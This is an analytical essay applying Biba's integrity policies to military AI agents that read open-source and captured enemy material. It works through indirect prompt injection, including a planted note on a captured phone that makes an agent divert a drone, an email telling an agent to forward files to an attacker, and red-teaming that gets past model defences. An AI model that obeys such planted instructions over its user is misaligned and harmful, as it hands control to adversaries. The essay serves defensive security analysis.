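# Biba's no-read-down rule and AI agents that must read open-source and captured material

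## The rule, the agents and the material they read

The Biba model is a set of rules for protecting the integrity of information in a computer system, meaning its freedom from improper change. Kenneth Biba developed it in the 1970s at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Its most awkward rule, "no read down", forbids a program to read data less trustworthy than the program itself, on the reasoning that bad input makes for bad output. An intelligence agent built on a language model is useful because it reads such data, including public posts, enemy broadcasts and captured phones, and its owners then want to rely on what it writes. The agent has nothing to work on if the rule is enforced, but without the rule an enemy can supply part of its input.

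### Subjects, objects and levels

Biba's vocabulary comes from military computer security. A subject is an active program or agent, and an object is the data it reads or writes: a file, a message, a database record. Each has a level. Whenever a subject tries to read or change an object, a component called the reference monitor checks the two levels against the rules and refuses any access the rules forbid. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, credits Roger Schell with the related idea, from the early 1970s, of a small core that checks every access, works correctly and is protected from tampering by other programs. Such a monitor needs only the subject's identity, the kind of access and the two levels, so it doesn't have to interpret the file's contents or the program's purpose.

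The levels can stand for secrecy or for integrity. The best-known model of the period, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, is about secrecy. It ranks information as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and Landwehr summarises it in two rules. Nobody may read information classified above their clearance ("no read up"), and nobody may lower the classification of information ("no write down"). The second rule guards against a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly copying what it reads to a place where its author can collect it. Biba extended this model to deal with unauthorised changes to data. An integrity level is a rank for protection against corruption, and a higher number means more trusted.

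Bell-LaPadula allows a program with a Secret clearance to read an anonymous public post, because its purpose is to keep secrets from reaching the public, and reading the post reveals none. The same program may also have a high integrity level, because people act on its output, while the post has the lowest, because anyone could have written it. Biba's rule then forbids the read, to keep unreliable material out of places people trust.

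| Attempted access | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| A Secret, highly trusted program reads an anonymous public post | Allowed | Refused: no read down |
| The same program writes to a public, untrusted file | Refused: no write down | Allowed |
| An unclassified, untrusted program writes into a Secret, trusted database | Allowed | Refused: no write up |

The two rankings are independent, and one object can carry both labels. The contents of a captured phone may well be Secret, because the enemy must not learn who has it, and still have the lowest integrity level, because the enemy wrote them.

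Formal models of this kind are usually stricter than the offices they are based on. Landwehr says this errs on the safe side, but warns that an overly restrictive model can produce a system its intended users won't accept. No read down is too restrictive in this way for an intelligence agent that must read open-source and captured material.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, a small piece at a time. An agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the usual description, in which the model plans steps towards a goal, uses tools such as search, databases or code execution, reads the results, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

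The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given to produce its next output. At the start, this contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, such as searching public posts for the name of a village. The model can't run the search itself, so ordinary software reads the call, runs it and adds the result to the context. The model then produces its next output from the longer text. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times before it finishes.

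A reference monitor can intervene when ordinary software picks up the agent's tool call. At that point it can check what the agent is trying to read or change, and refuse the call. It cannot inspect or control what happens inside the model between calls.

Instructions and data reach the model in the same stream. Special markers show where the user's request ends and a search result begins, and developers train their models to give the user's words more authority than a web page's. This training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in a search result, because it computes each piece of output from the whole context. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending the command and the data separately, so that a customer's name can never run as a command. Language models have no separation that firm. Someone who expects an agent to read a page can therefore plant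 text in it that the agent may follow as an instruction, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Researchers test defences against it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style agent tasks with injected attacks.

Biba's rule fits agents better than it fit much of the software of his day, because a document that an agent reads becomes part of the text that determines what it does next. A well-written program that counts the words in a document will count them correctly even if every sentence is a lie, so the rule is overcautious for that program. Once a hostile post is in an agent's context, any later tool call might depend on it, and nothing in the call shows whether it does.

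### What the agents read

Open-source material is publicly available information collected for intelligence, such as news reports, social media posts, broadcasts, public records and commercial satellite images. The term is unrelated to open-source software. The US began monitoring foreign radio systematically in 1941, and the Central Intelligence Agency's Open Source Enterprise descends from the service that did this. Military intelligence staffs do the same work closer to the fighting, where a video posted by a villager may be the first sign that a convoy has moved.

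Captured material is what an armed force takes from an adversary, such as documents, phones, laptops and drives. Soldiers collect it from prisoners, the dead and the buildings they search, and specialists then copy, translate and sift it. In the United States this work is called document and media exploitation, and the Defense Intelligence Agency runs a National Media Exploitation Center for it. The volumes are large, which helps explain why people want a machine to do the first reading. In 2017 the CIA released nearly 470,000 files from the 2011 raid on a single site, Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan.

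Open-source and captured material both belong at the lowest integrity level. Anyone, including the enemy, can write a public post. Captured files mostly come from the enemy, who usually wrote them for their own use, so they can be more candid than any broadcast. But an enemy who expects a search can plant misleading documents. In 1943 British intelligence put false invasion plans on a corpse and let it wash ashore in Spain, where the papers reached the Germans. A low level means only that nobody on the receiving side controlled what went into a document, so the document may still be true.

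### Military agents in 2026

Public accounts of military AI tend not to distinguish between software in daily use, software that officials have just launched and software that exists only in presentations. The distinction matters because the conflict with Biba's rule is pressing only where an agent both reads hostile material and can take consequential actions.

The US military already uses a big targeting system, Maven Smart System, which merges data feeds and intelligence for commanders and is made by the software company Palantir. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it grew from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does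 It Do?* reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. It also says a user can pick a target the software has detected and compare ways of striking it on the same screen, which shows how short the path from data to strike has become. The detection CSIS describes is done by computer-vision models on satellite and drone images, so Maven's use alone isn't evidence that language-model agents are choosing what to look at.

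Language models are also in wide use, mostly for paperwork. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok were added at the end of August 2026, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel have used the portal and that staff have built 100,000 agents on it for their jobs. The headline of *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher user count. Officials also plan to bring frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks. Some models were handling classified work before that, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent,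 2026) describes the Pentagon moving such work from Anthropic to other suppliers.

The Army also uses cyber agents to search the Pentagon's network. In August its cyber command had 17 "agentic" elements doing this every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that humans were still responsible for all of the risk. In *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Eubank explained that the agents first train in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then work in the real network while people check and retrain them. The command loosens the limits on the agents as they improve. It therefore trusts an agent more as its record improves, whereas under Biba's rule trust also depends on what the agent has just read.

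Agent Network is the programme closest to the problem, but its status is the least clear. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* covered the announcement in June 2026. The network's agents are to scan intelligence feeds and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the official release from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), announces a launch with three regional commands. But it also promises testing "throughout development and fielding", which suggests that much of the network has yet to be built. The release states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but gives no rule for what an agent may do after reading something hostile.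 A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge.

Keeping a commander in charge of the decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds if the enemy wrote some of the material behind the options. Davidovic goes further and argues that some of these agents can't be justified in lethal settings at all, because they take over deciding what to look for and how to interpret it, which leaves too little to human judgment. To show their appeal, Davidovic describes an agent that reads a loosely worded report of vehicles near a tree line at dusk, matches it with heat readings from the night before and flags a threat unprompted. The same example shows the danger if the report was planted. Davidovic also admits that it is unclear how widely such agents are used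 in practice, and finds no public evidence that Lattice, a comparable battle-management platform from the arms company Anduril, is built around a language-model agent.

ECHOTRIBBLE is still a plan. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, published in The Intercept in October, Biddle (2026) reported from leaked documents that the Army wants agents to move through adversaries' computer systems and "neutralize" targets there, which could mean disabling or deleting them. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found in public records that the Army had narrowed papers from 65 companies to a single bid on 8 October. Slides from June scheduled a prototype for around 23 November, but in October there was still no contract. If the Army builds it, nearly everything such an agent reads on an adversary's machine will in effect be captured material, which the agent will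 read on the spot without a specialist examining it first.

### An invented example

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to find out whether the enemy has moved rocket launchers into a district. The agent has access to public posts and to the contents of a phone that soldiers took from a prisoner. Two posts and a message on the phone place a launcher at a farm. The agent, the farm, the phone and the three integrity levels are all made up.

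| Object | Level | What the agent would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and the captured phone | 0 | Read |
| Draft summary marked "unverified" | 0 | Write |
| Entry in the database of enemy positions | 1 | Write |
| Drone tasking (an order sending a drone to look at the farm) | 1 | Write |
| Target nomination (a formal proposal to add the farm to the list of possible targets) | 2 | Write |

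The agent starts at level 2 because its job includes making a nomination, which the no-write-up rule forbids for any subject below that level. At level 2 it may write every item in the table, but the no-read-down rule keeps it from reading the posts and the phone, so it can't learn about the launcher. If it starts at level 0 instead, it can read everything, find the farm and draft the summary, but it can't make the database entry or send the drone to check.

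## What Biba's 1977 report says

The two rules that stop the agent in the example belong to the strict integrity policy, one of several policies against tampering that Biba (1977) worked out for the US Air Force in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*. The Air Force wanted one shared computer to handle classified work for many users, and it already had a formal policy for keeping secrets. Of Biba's three main policies, strict integrity is the one that became well known under his name, as Millen recounts in *Biba Model* (2011). The other two let a program read untrustworthy material, though both have drawbacks.

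### Keeping to a code of behaviour

Biba takes a dictionary definition of personal integrity, adherence to a code of values, and applies it to machines. A subsystem is a set of programs and data defined by its function or privileges. It has integrity if people can trust it "to adhere to a well-defined code of behavior". This definition does not require the code to be good or the data to be accurate, so a database that stores exactly what its authorised clerks type has integrity even when the clerks are mistaken.

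The model also assumes that someone outside the system has already judged the subsystem sound, perhaps by program verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. The policies only protect that soundness against outside attack. Biba compares these attacks to threats to a person's life, which can be direct, like a stranger with a knife, or indirect, like a stranger who poisons food. Access rules can help keep out such attackers, but they can't correct faults inside a program, which are like a person's neglect of their own health. Biba leaves those faults to verification.

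Indirect prompt injection works like the poison. The enemy touches only a post or a phone that the agent will read, never the agent or the target list.

Language models fit the starting assumption badly, because nobody has proved that one keeps to a code of behaviour, or written such a code precisely enough to attempt the proof. *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, explains that this matters more for integrity than for secrecy, because a program can't leak a secret it has never read but can introduce bad information without reading anything. For example, no rule about reading will prevent a model from inventing a grid reference for the launcher.

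Irvine and Levin conclude in *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems* that a subject's integrity label should be no higher than that of the code it runs, and that code somebody "found on the street" should have a low one. The agent in the example therefore starts at level 2 only because somebody has decided that the model and the software around it are good enough for that level.

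### Levels by the damage sabotage would do

Biba's main example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs use it for unimportant jobs, but the military's logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. Nearly everyone should be able to read it, but almost nobody should be able to change it. A single secrecy label can't express that, so the database needs a second label. A low secrecy label lets every unclassified program read and alter the routes, while a high one hides them from most of the programs that need them.

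Biba assigns an object's integrity level according to the damage to national security that sabotaging it could cause, just as its secrecy level depends on the damage that disclosing it could cause. He uses the same names for both kinds of level. Unauthorised change to an object could cause exceptionally grave damage if its integrity class is TOP SECRET, serious damage if it is SECRET, and damage if it is CONFIDENTIAL. The shared names are confusing, because a route map may be TOP SECRET for integrity and open to every reader.

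People get their levels from their security clearances, on the assumption that someone trusted with a secret probably won't tamper with data either. A program's level must lie within its user's range and be no higher than its job requires, so the agent gets level 2.

Target nominations suit this scheme because a false one could lead to an attack on a farm. The captured phone suits it less well because its level 0 in the example reflects who wrote the messages, not how much harm changing them would do. Biba assigns levels by importance but then treats a high level as a sign that the content isn't malicious. That inference holds only if someone has kept malicious content out of the important objects from the start.

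A full integrity level can also include compartments, such as logistics or budget control, and then some pairs of levels cannot be compared. Young's *Modeling Integrity* gives the example of a program labelled for compartments A and B and a file labelled for B and C. Both are rated low, but the program may neither read nor write the file because neither set of compartments contains the other. The rocket-launcher example has no compartments, so any two of its levels can be compared.

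### The strict integrity policy

Biba distinguishes three kinds of access. A subject observes an object when it reads information that can make a difference to what the subject does next. It modifies an object when a later reader could notice the change. It invokes another subject when it asks that subject for a service. Writing il(x) for the integrity level of x, the strict policy keeps all levels fixed and has three axioms:

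- A3.6: if s observes o, then il(s) ≤ il(o). A subject may read only objects at its own level or above, which is the rule "no read down".
- A3.7: if s modifies o, then il(o) ≤ il(s). A subject may change only objects at its own level or below, which is "no write up".
- A3.8: if s₁ invokes s₂, then il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁). A subject may call only on subjects at its own level or below.

The rule for invocation has the same direction as the rule for writing because a call changes what the called program does. In Biba's scheme, the call itself gives the caller no information, so the called subject must invoke the caller to send back an answer. A3.8 then applies in both directions, and the two levels must be equal. A level-2 agent could hand a job to a level-0 helper but never receive the reply. The dual-LLM pattern, which *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes as one model with tools and another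 that reads untrusted data, stays close to the strict policy and needs some way around this restriction.

In return for these restrictions the owner gets a theorem, T3.2: no chain of reads and writes can carry information upward. Biba first defines an information transfer path. It is a series of objects o₁, o₂, …, oₙ₊₁ and a series of subjects s₁, …, sₙ in which each subject sᵢ reads oᵢ and writes oᵢ₊₁. The theorem is that if such a path exists under the strict policy, then il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁). The proof is short:

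1. Take any step i. Since sᵢ read oᵢ, A3.6 gives il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ).
2. Since sᵢ also wrote oᵢ₊₁, A3.7 gives il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ).
3. Together these give il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ), so each object on the path is no more trusted than the one before it.
4. The relation ≤ carries over from step to step, so the last object is no more trusted than the first.

Suppose one agent reads the captured phone and writes the draft summary, and another reads the summary and makes the database entry. That path would lead from level 0 to level 1, so by the theorem the monitor must refuse some access on it. The second agent can't read the summary if it is at level 1, and can't write the entry if it is at level 0. Adding more agents, or translating or rewording the message, doesn't change this, because the proof doesn't depend on what the objects contain.

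The guarantee covers only accesses that the monitor controls. If an analyst reads the draft summary and types the database entry by hand, the enemy's message still reaches the database through the analyst. Biba adds that the guarantee also depends on how well people have assigned the levels.

Noninterference is the requirement that untrusted input have no effect on trusted results. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, calls this too strong for agents, since a useful agent lets untrusted content influence what it does. The same objection applies to T3.2, which is closely related to noninterference. If the captured phone can have no effect on the database of enemy positions, it is of little use to the people who maintain that database.

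### Policies that allow the read

Under the low-water mark policy a subject may read anything, but it falls to the level of what it has read. Axiom A3.1 sets the reader's new level, il′(s), after each observation:

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

A3.2 and A3.3 repeat the strict policy's rules for writing and invoking. The monitor applies them to the subject's current level, which can fall but never rise.

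In the example, the agent might begin by checking the database of enemy positions, which is at level 1. The agent then falls from level 2 to level 1 and can no longer nominate a target. When it opens the phone, it falls to level 0 and can write only the draft summary. A drone tasking that the agent sent before it opened the phone was legitimate, because nothing on the phone could have affected it.

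Biba proves the same theorem for this policy as for the strict one. By the time a subject writes, its level is at least as low as that of everything it has read, so information still can't move upward. The subject can regain its level only by starting afresh. For an agent, that would mean an empty context with no information about the farm. If it reads its own draft summary to recover that information, it drops to 0 again.

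Taint-tracking defences follow much the same idea, carrying a label from each input to everything computed from it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) states Biba's reading rule in its low-water form, so "Biba" in writing about agents doesn't always mean the strict policy.

Biba also considers lowering the object's level instead of refusing the write. After reading the phone, the agent could write its nomination, but the nomination would drop to level 0. Biba thinks this is poorly suited to computers because careless subjects would gradually bring everything down to the lowest level, and because the policy only makes improper changes visible and doesn't prevent them.

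The ring policy drops the restriction on reading and keeps every level fixed. Its two axioms again match the strict policy's rules for writing and invoking. Under A3.4, if s modifies o, then il(o) ≤ il(s). Under A3.5, if s₁ invokes s₂, then il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁). The policy is named after the protection rings in the hardware of Multics, the operating system that the Air Force project was building on. It allows a level-2 agent to read the phone and then nominate the farm. Biba makes the subject responsible for validating what it reads, and wants some form of program verification to ensure this. Anyone who lets an agent read hostile posts and relies on its judgment to spot planted material is in effect using the ring policy, usually without the verification Biba wanted.

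The audit variant of the low-water mark refuses nothing. It gives each subject and object a current corruption level, cl, and updates it with every access:

- when s reads o, cl′(s) = min(cl(s), cl(o));
- when s writes o, cl′(o) = min(cl(s), cl(o)).

An object's corruption level is the lowest level of any information that could have gone into it. Biba notes that a closer analysis of what each program actually used could refine this level. If the agent reads the phone and nominates the farm, the nomination stands, with a recorded corruption level of 0. An officer who looks at the record will know to ask where the information came from. But if the agent has also sent the drone, it may reach the farm before an officer looks at the record.

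The table gives the outcome for an agent that tries to read the posts and the phone before it writes anything.

| Policy | Can it read the posts and phone? | Its level afterwards | What it can then write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, starting at 2 | No | 2 | Everything, but it has learned nothing about the farm |
| Strict, starting at 0 | Yes | 0 | The draft summary |
| Low-water mark, starting at 2 | Yes | 0 | The draft summary |
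| Ring, starting at 2 | Yes | 2 | Everything |
| Audit, starting at 2 | Yes | 2, with a recorded corruption level of 0 | Everything, each item with a recorded corruption level of 0 |

Starting the strict agent at level 1 would let it read the existing database and add to it, but it still couldn't open the phone.

### The policy Biba recommends

Biba recommends the strict policy for users' programs because it gives the best practicable protection against Trojan horses and is simple enough for people to understand and for an authority to certify. The low-water mark policy protects about as well, but Biba says it has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. Each read may shrink the set of objects a program can change, so a program can accidentally lose write access to the files it needs to finish its job. The strict policy refuses the read instead, and the program can continue at the same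 integrity level.

Biba concedes that the strict policy will be too cumbersome in some settings and says the ring policy is a workable alternative there. The ring policy still blocks direct sabotage, but protection against indirect sabotage then depends on programmers' conventions and programs' own checks, and Biba says nobody can give assurances about those. The audit variant may help administrators in a generally benign environment, but it is "useless for the prevention of integrity compromise". None of the policies does much about unintentional errors by a program with the right privileges.

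Biba hopes that programmers' trouble with policies like no-read-down will often fade as people get used to them. That was plausible for logistics software, whose owners could arrange for it to use only vetted route data. Familiarity won't help the owners of an AI intelligence agent, because they can't arrange for the enemy to send vetted messages.

Karger, Austel and Toll (2000) report in *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* that Biba's model had seen little practical use by then, even for conventional software. They blame the difficulty of deciding which programs deserve a high integrity level. They trace that difficulty to the model's origin, since it was derived from the mathematics of the secrecy model, while the secrecy model had grown out of existing military practice. They also complain that Biba's strict integrity policy makes no provision for a well-built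 program whose job is to take in low-integrity data and decide whether it is fit to use. An AI agent that reads open-source or captured material has that job, though it is doubtful that any present agent is built well enough to do it.

### Secrecy and integrity labels together

A military system will want both kinds of protection, so each subject and object needs two labels. Ray (2018), in *Mandatory Access Control for Integrity*, writes the secrecy level as λ and the integrity level as ω. Subject S may read object O only if λ(S) ≥ λ(O) and ω(S) ≤ ω(O). It may write O only if λ(S) ≤ λ(O) and ω(S) ≥ ω(O). Biba charts the nine possible combinations, which come out as follows:

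| | Object more secret than the subject | Equally secret | Less secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object more trusted than the subject | No access | Read | Read |
| Equally trusted | Write | Read and write | Read |
| Less trusted | Write | Write | No access |

Suppose the agent is cleared for Secret and has integrity level 2. The captured phone is Secret with integrity level 0, which puts it in the middle of the bottom row, so the agent may write to the copy of the phone's files but may not read them. The public posts are unclassified with integrity level 0, which puts them in the bottom right corner, so the agent may neither read nor write to them. If the agent drops to integrity level 0, it can read both. Its draft summary must then be Secret, even if everything in it came from the public posts, because a Secret subject may not write to an unclassified object.

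File systems make the problem worse. Someone who can rename a folder can make a trusted file name point to a different file, so Biba requires every folder to have at least the integrity level of what it holds. A folder's contents, however, are at least as secret as the folder. Files deeper in the tree may therefore be more secret, less trusted or both. Biba gives an example of a process that can't read one file because the file's integrity is too low, a second because its secrecy is too high, and a third for both reasons.

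If one label L is used for both secrecy and integrity, a subject S can read an object O only when L(O) ≤ L(S) for secrecy and L(S) ≤ L(O) for integrity, so their labels must be equal. Writing requires the same two conditions. Every subject can therefore read and write only at its own level. Ray calls this a trivial information flow policy because nothing moves between levels.

The shared label is also unsafe for captured material. Because the phone is Secret, the enemy's messages on it would have the same rating as the army's own Secret files. An agent labeled Secret couldn't read a newspaper, but it could read a planted message and copy it into a Secret target list.

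Biba mentions one way to use only the secrecy labels where even the ring policy is too restrictive. Subjects may still read less secret objects but may change only objects at their own secrecy level. This stops less-cleared programs from altering more secret files, but it can't protect the transport routes, which everyone must be able to read and hardly anyone may change.

### Executing as a form of reading

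To run a program, a subject has to fetch the instructions from the object that holds them. Biba's model treats this fetch as a kind of observation and has no separate rule for running programs. A3.6 therefore forbids a level-2 subject to run a level-0 program, just as it forbids the subject to read a level-0 file.

Later writers separated reading from executing. Shirley and Schell (1981), in *Mechanism Sufficiency Validation by Assignment*, describe a policy they call program integrity, under which a subject may run only programs at its own level or above and modify only objects at its own level or below, but may read anything. They accept some risk of indirect damage in exchange for flexibility. They also show that the Multics rings can enforce this policy, although the rings alone can't enforce Biba's strict one. Karger and colleagues build on the idea by giving each process one integrity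 level for reading and another for writing and executing. An evaluator can then certify a particular program to read material below the level at which it writes.

This compromise works well for conventional software, since a word counter can safely open a hostile document, but a language-model agent may follow instructions planted in it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward all files to an attacker. According to *Language-Based Agent Control*, OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, one of the company's earlier models. Giving an agent permission to read a document therefore also lets it execute the document's instructions, even if the access rules grant only read permission.

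The analogy isn't perfect, because a processor executes every instruction in a program it runs, while a model may ignore a planted instruction or follow it only some of the time. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) models this with two components. A parser determines whether a piece of untrusted text counts as an instruction and which tool call it specifies. An oracle fixes in advance the steps at which the model follows such instructions. Neither component would matter for an ordinary processor, because its design determines what counts as an instruction and it always executes them.

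Developers can make a model obey planted orders less often, which nobody can do with a processor. This helps a reference monitor little, because it still can't identify which requests a planted order caused. A rule based on labels therefore has to treat everything the agent has read as a possible source of such orders.

The comparison with execution also leaves out documents that contain no orders. Biba defines observation as testing information in a way that leads the observer into one state rather than another. If the agent believes a false message about a rocket launcher and nominates the farm, the message has changed the agent's state without giving it an order. No read down would have kept the message out, but a rule against executing hostile text would not have.

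## Two harms from a hostile document: obeying it and believing it

An agent obeys a hostile document when it follows an instruction planted in it. It believes one when it draws a false conclusion from planted evidence, without following any planted instruction. Biba's no-read-down rule would prevent both harms, but an agent allowed to read hostile documents needs other protection against each.

### Both harms on one phone

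Suppose the enemy expects soldiers to capture the phone and prepares it. In one version, the messages about the launcher are genuine, but the enemy has added a note for any AI system that reads the files. The agent follows the note, leaving the farm out of its summary and sending the drone to an empty valley at the other end of the district. An analyst who compared the drone tasking with the messages would see that something had gone wrong, because nobody asked about the valley and no message mentions it.

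In the other version the phone contains no such note. The message that places a launcher at the farm is a lie, the two public posts come from the same people, and a family lives at the farm. The agent does everything its user asked. It reads the three items, finds that they agree and nominates the farm. An analyst who retraced its steps would find nothing wrong and might well have reached the same conclusion.

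The reference monitor is no better placed than the analyst. It could check whether the drone tasking in the first version fits the user's request, but the nomination in the second is exactly the kind of action the user wanted. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* makes this point about an agent that reviews scientific papers, which a manipulative paper can push towards a generous verdict without causing any unauthorised tool calls.

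Obeying a hostile document is a mistake that language models make and people rarely do. An intelligence officer who finds an enemy order doesn't carry it out. But people have always made the mistake of believing hostile documents, and a perfectly loyal agent could make it too.

Some attacks fall between the two. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, built tests in which the planted value has the same type as the genuine one, so a system that accepts only, say, a web address from the untrusted page will accept the attacker's address. Likewise, a false grid reference on the phone looks like a true one. The answer to "Is there a launcher at the farm?" is a single bit, which they argue can be enough to steer an agent down the attacker's path.

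### Judgment integrity

*Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, as the paper calls its overall goal, has separate conditions for the two harms. Instruction integrity requires that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, and the agent that flew its drone to the valley breaks it. Judgment integrity is about the conclusions an agent reaches. Let q be the user's query, d the untrusted data the agent must read to answer it, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. An attacker adds some content δ to the data, which gives d ⊕ δ. The addition is task-irrelevant if it leaves unchanged the true answer that a correct reasoner would produce. Judgment integrity requires that for every task-irrelevant δ,

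J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

The agent's decision must depend only on the task-relevant content. Praise that a scientist inserts into their own paper adds nothing to its contribution, so a reviewing agent should give the paper the same score with or without it. The agent reading the phone has to determine whether the enemy has moved launchers into the district. Its answer shouldn't change if somebody puts the message about the farm in capital letters, because the capitals add no evidence.

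The paper doesn't discuss planted evidence, but its definition implies that a well-made lie passes this test. A false message that places a launcher at the farm is highly relevant to the query. A correct reasoner who had only the phone and the posts would take it into account, so the condition doesn't require the agent to ignore it.

One could read "true answer" more strictly, as the launcher's actual position. The lie doesn't change that position, so on this reading it is irrelevant and must not affect the agent. But the agent could meet that condition only by knowing which messages are false, which is what it was trying to find out. No reader of evidence could be sure of meeting this standard, whereas engineers could test whether an agent meets the one from the first reading.

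A useless agent can also satisfy the condition. An agent that answers "no launchers" whatever it reads has a constant J, so no addition to the data can change its decision. Biba's strict policy has the same effect here, because the phone can't influence an agent that isn't allowed to open it. We therefore need a separate measure of how good the agent's answers are, in addition to judgment integrity.

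The paper calls this the least developed of its conditions. Engineers can keep untrusted text from influencing the choice of tool, or track where the value in a tool call came from, but they can't keep evidence away from a judgment that depends on it.

### Three captured documents

Armies faced this problem long before computers. On 13 September 1862, during the American Civil War, Union soldiers near Frederick, Maryland, found a copy of a Confederate order wrapped around some cigars. It showed that Robert E. Lee had divided his army and where he had sent the parts. A Union staff officer vouched for the signature of Lee's adjutant. George McClellan, the Union commander, accepted the order as genuine and had his cavalry check whether the enemy had marched as it described. His troops attacked the mountain passes the next day and fought Lee at Antietam on the 17th, after which Lee withdrew to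 Virginia. Historians still argue about whether McClellan moved fast enough, but he could not have used the order if he had refused to read it.

The order consisted almost entirely of instructions, such as which road one general should take and which town another should seize. Union officers read these instructions without any inclination to follow them. If an AI agent's protective filter had deleted everything phrased as a command, it would have removed almost all of the most valuable document of the campaign.

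On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft came down by mistake near Mechelen-aan-de-Maas in Belgium. An officer on board was carrying part of the plan for an attack through Belgium and the Netherlands, and he tried to burn it. The Belgians recovered scorched pages and had to decide whether Germany had staged the episode. They let the officer talk to German attachés in a bugged room, heard him assure them that he had destroyed the papers, and took this as a sign that the papers were real. Some Allied officers still suspected a plant, and the attack expected in mid-January never came.

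The papers were genuine but became outdated. In February Germany moved its main attack south to the Ardennes, and in May the best French and British mobile forces advanced into Belgium while the main attack came behind them. Historians disagree about how far the loss of the papers caused the change, but the Germans knew that they had lost them. An enemy who knows that a phone has been captured can likewise move the launcher, and a drone sent to the location given in a message that was true when it was written will then reach an empty farm.

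Operation Mincemeat is a clear example of a lie that was believed. In 1943 the British planted letters on a corpse suggesting that the Allies would land in Greece and that any sign of an attack on Sicily would be a feint. German army intelligence judged the letters authentic. Germany sent an armoured division from France to Greece, and the Allies landed in Sicily in July. The letters were probably not the only cause, since Hitler already feared an attack on the Balkans and other British deceptions pointed the same way.

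The letters gave the Germans no instructions. The deception also shows how hard "task-irrelevant" is to apply in intelligence work. The British put love letters and theatre ticket stubs in the dead man's pockets because they expected a careful analyst to use such details to judge whether the courier had been a real person. A reader might still call these items irrelevant to the question of where the Allies would land, since they had nothing to do with Sicily.

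These three finds would all get the same integrity label, level 0, because each came from an enemy. A rule against reading such papers would have kept the Germans from a serious mistake in 1943, but it would also have denied McClellan the best intelligence of his career.

### The price of refusing and the price of believing

Some simple arithmetic shows why neither policy is right for every action. Let p be the chance that the message about the farm is true, B the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and C the harm of acting on it if it is false. On average, acting is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

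p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that finding a real launcher is nine times as good as wasting a drone flight is bad. Then the agent should send the drone if the message has better than a one in ten chance of being true. For the nomination, suppose that an attack on a family's farm is nine times as bad as hitting a launcher is good. Then the message needs better than a nine in ten chance of being true. The figures are invented and the comparison is crude, but a message with an even chance of being true easily justifies the flight and falls well short of justifying the nomination.

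An agent that refuses to read the phone treats every action as if it needed as much caution as the nomination, so it gives up the drone flight, which would have taken little effort and might have settled the matter. If the agent instead believes whatever is on the phone, it will make the nomination with only as much caution as the flight needs.

Estimating p is hard. An agent can be misled if it relies on how often messages on captured phones have turned out to be true, because most of those phones belonged to people who didn't expect anyone else to read them. An enemy who prepares a phone tries to make p look high, as the British did with the ticket stubs, so the agent will be most confident when it has most reason to suspect deception.

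### Instructions written for machine readers

People are already writing text for AI systems to find. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched roughly half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, then removed tutorials, news articles and other innocent uses. The paper's headline figures are 1.2 billion web addresses and about 15,300 injections, but only 12,075 of the 15,387 confirmed injections came from the crawl. The others came from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. The injections from the crawl were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and on just 285 hosts.

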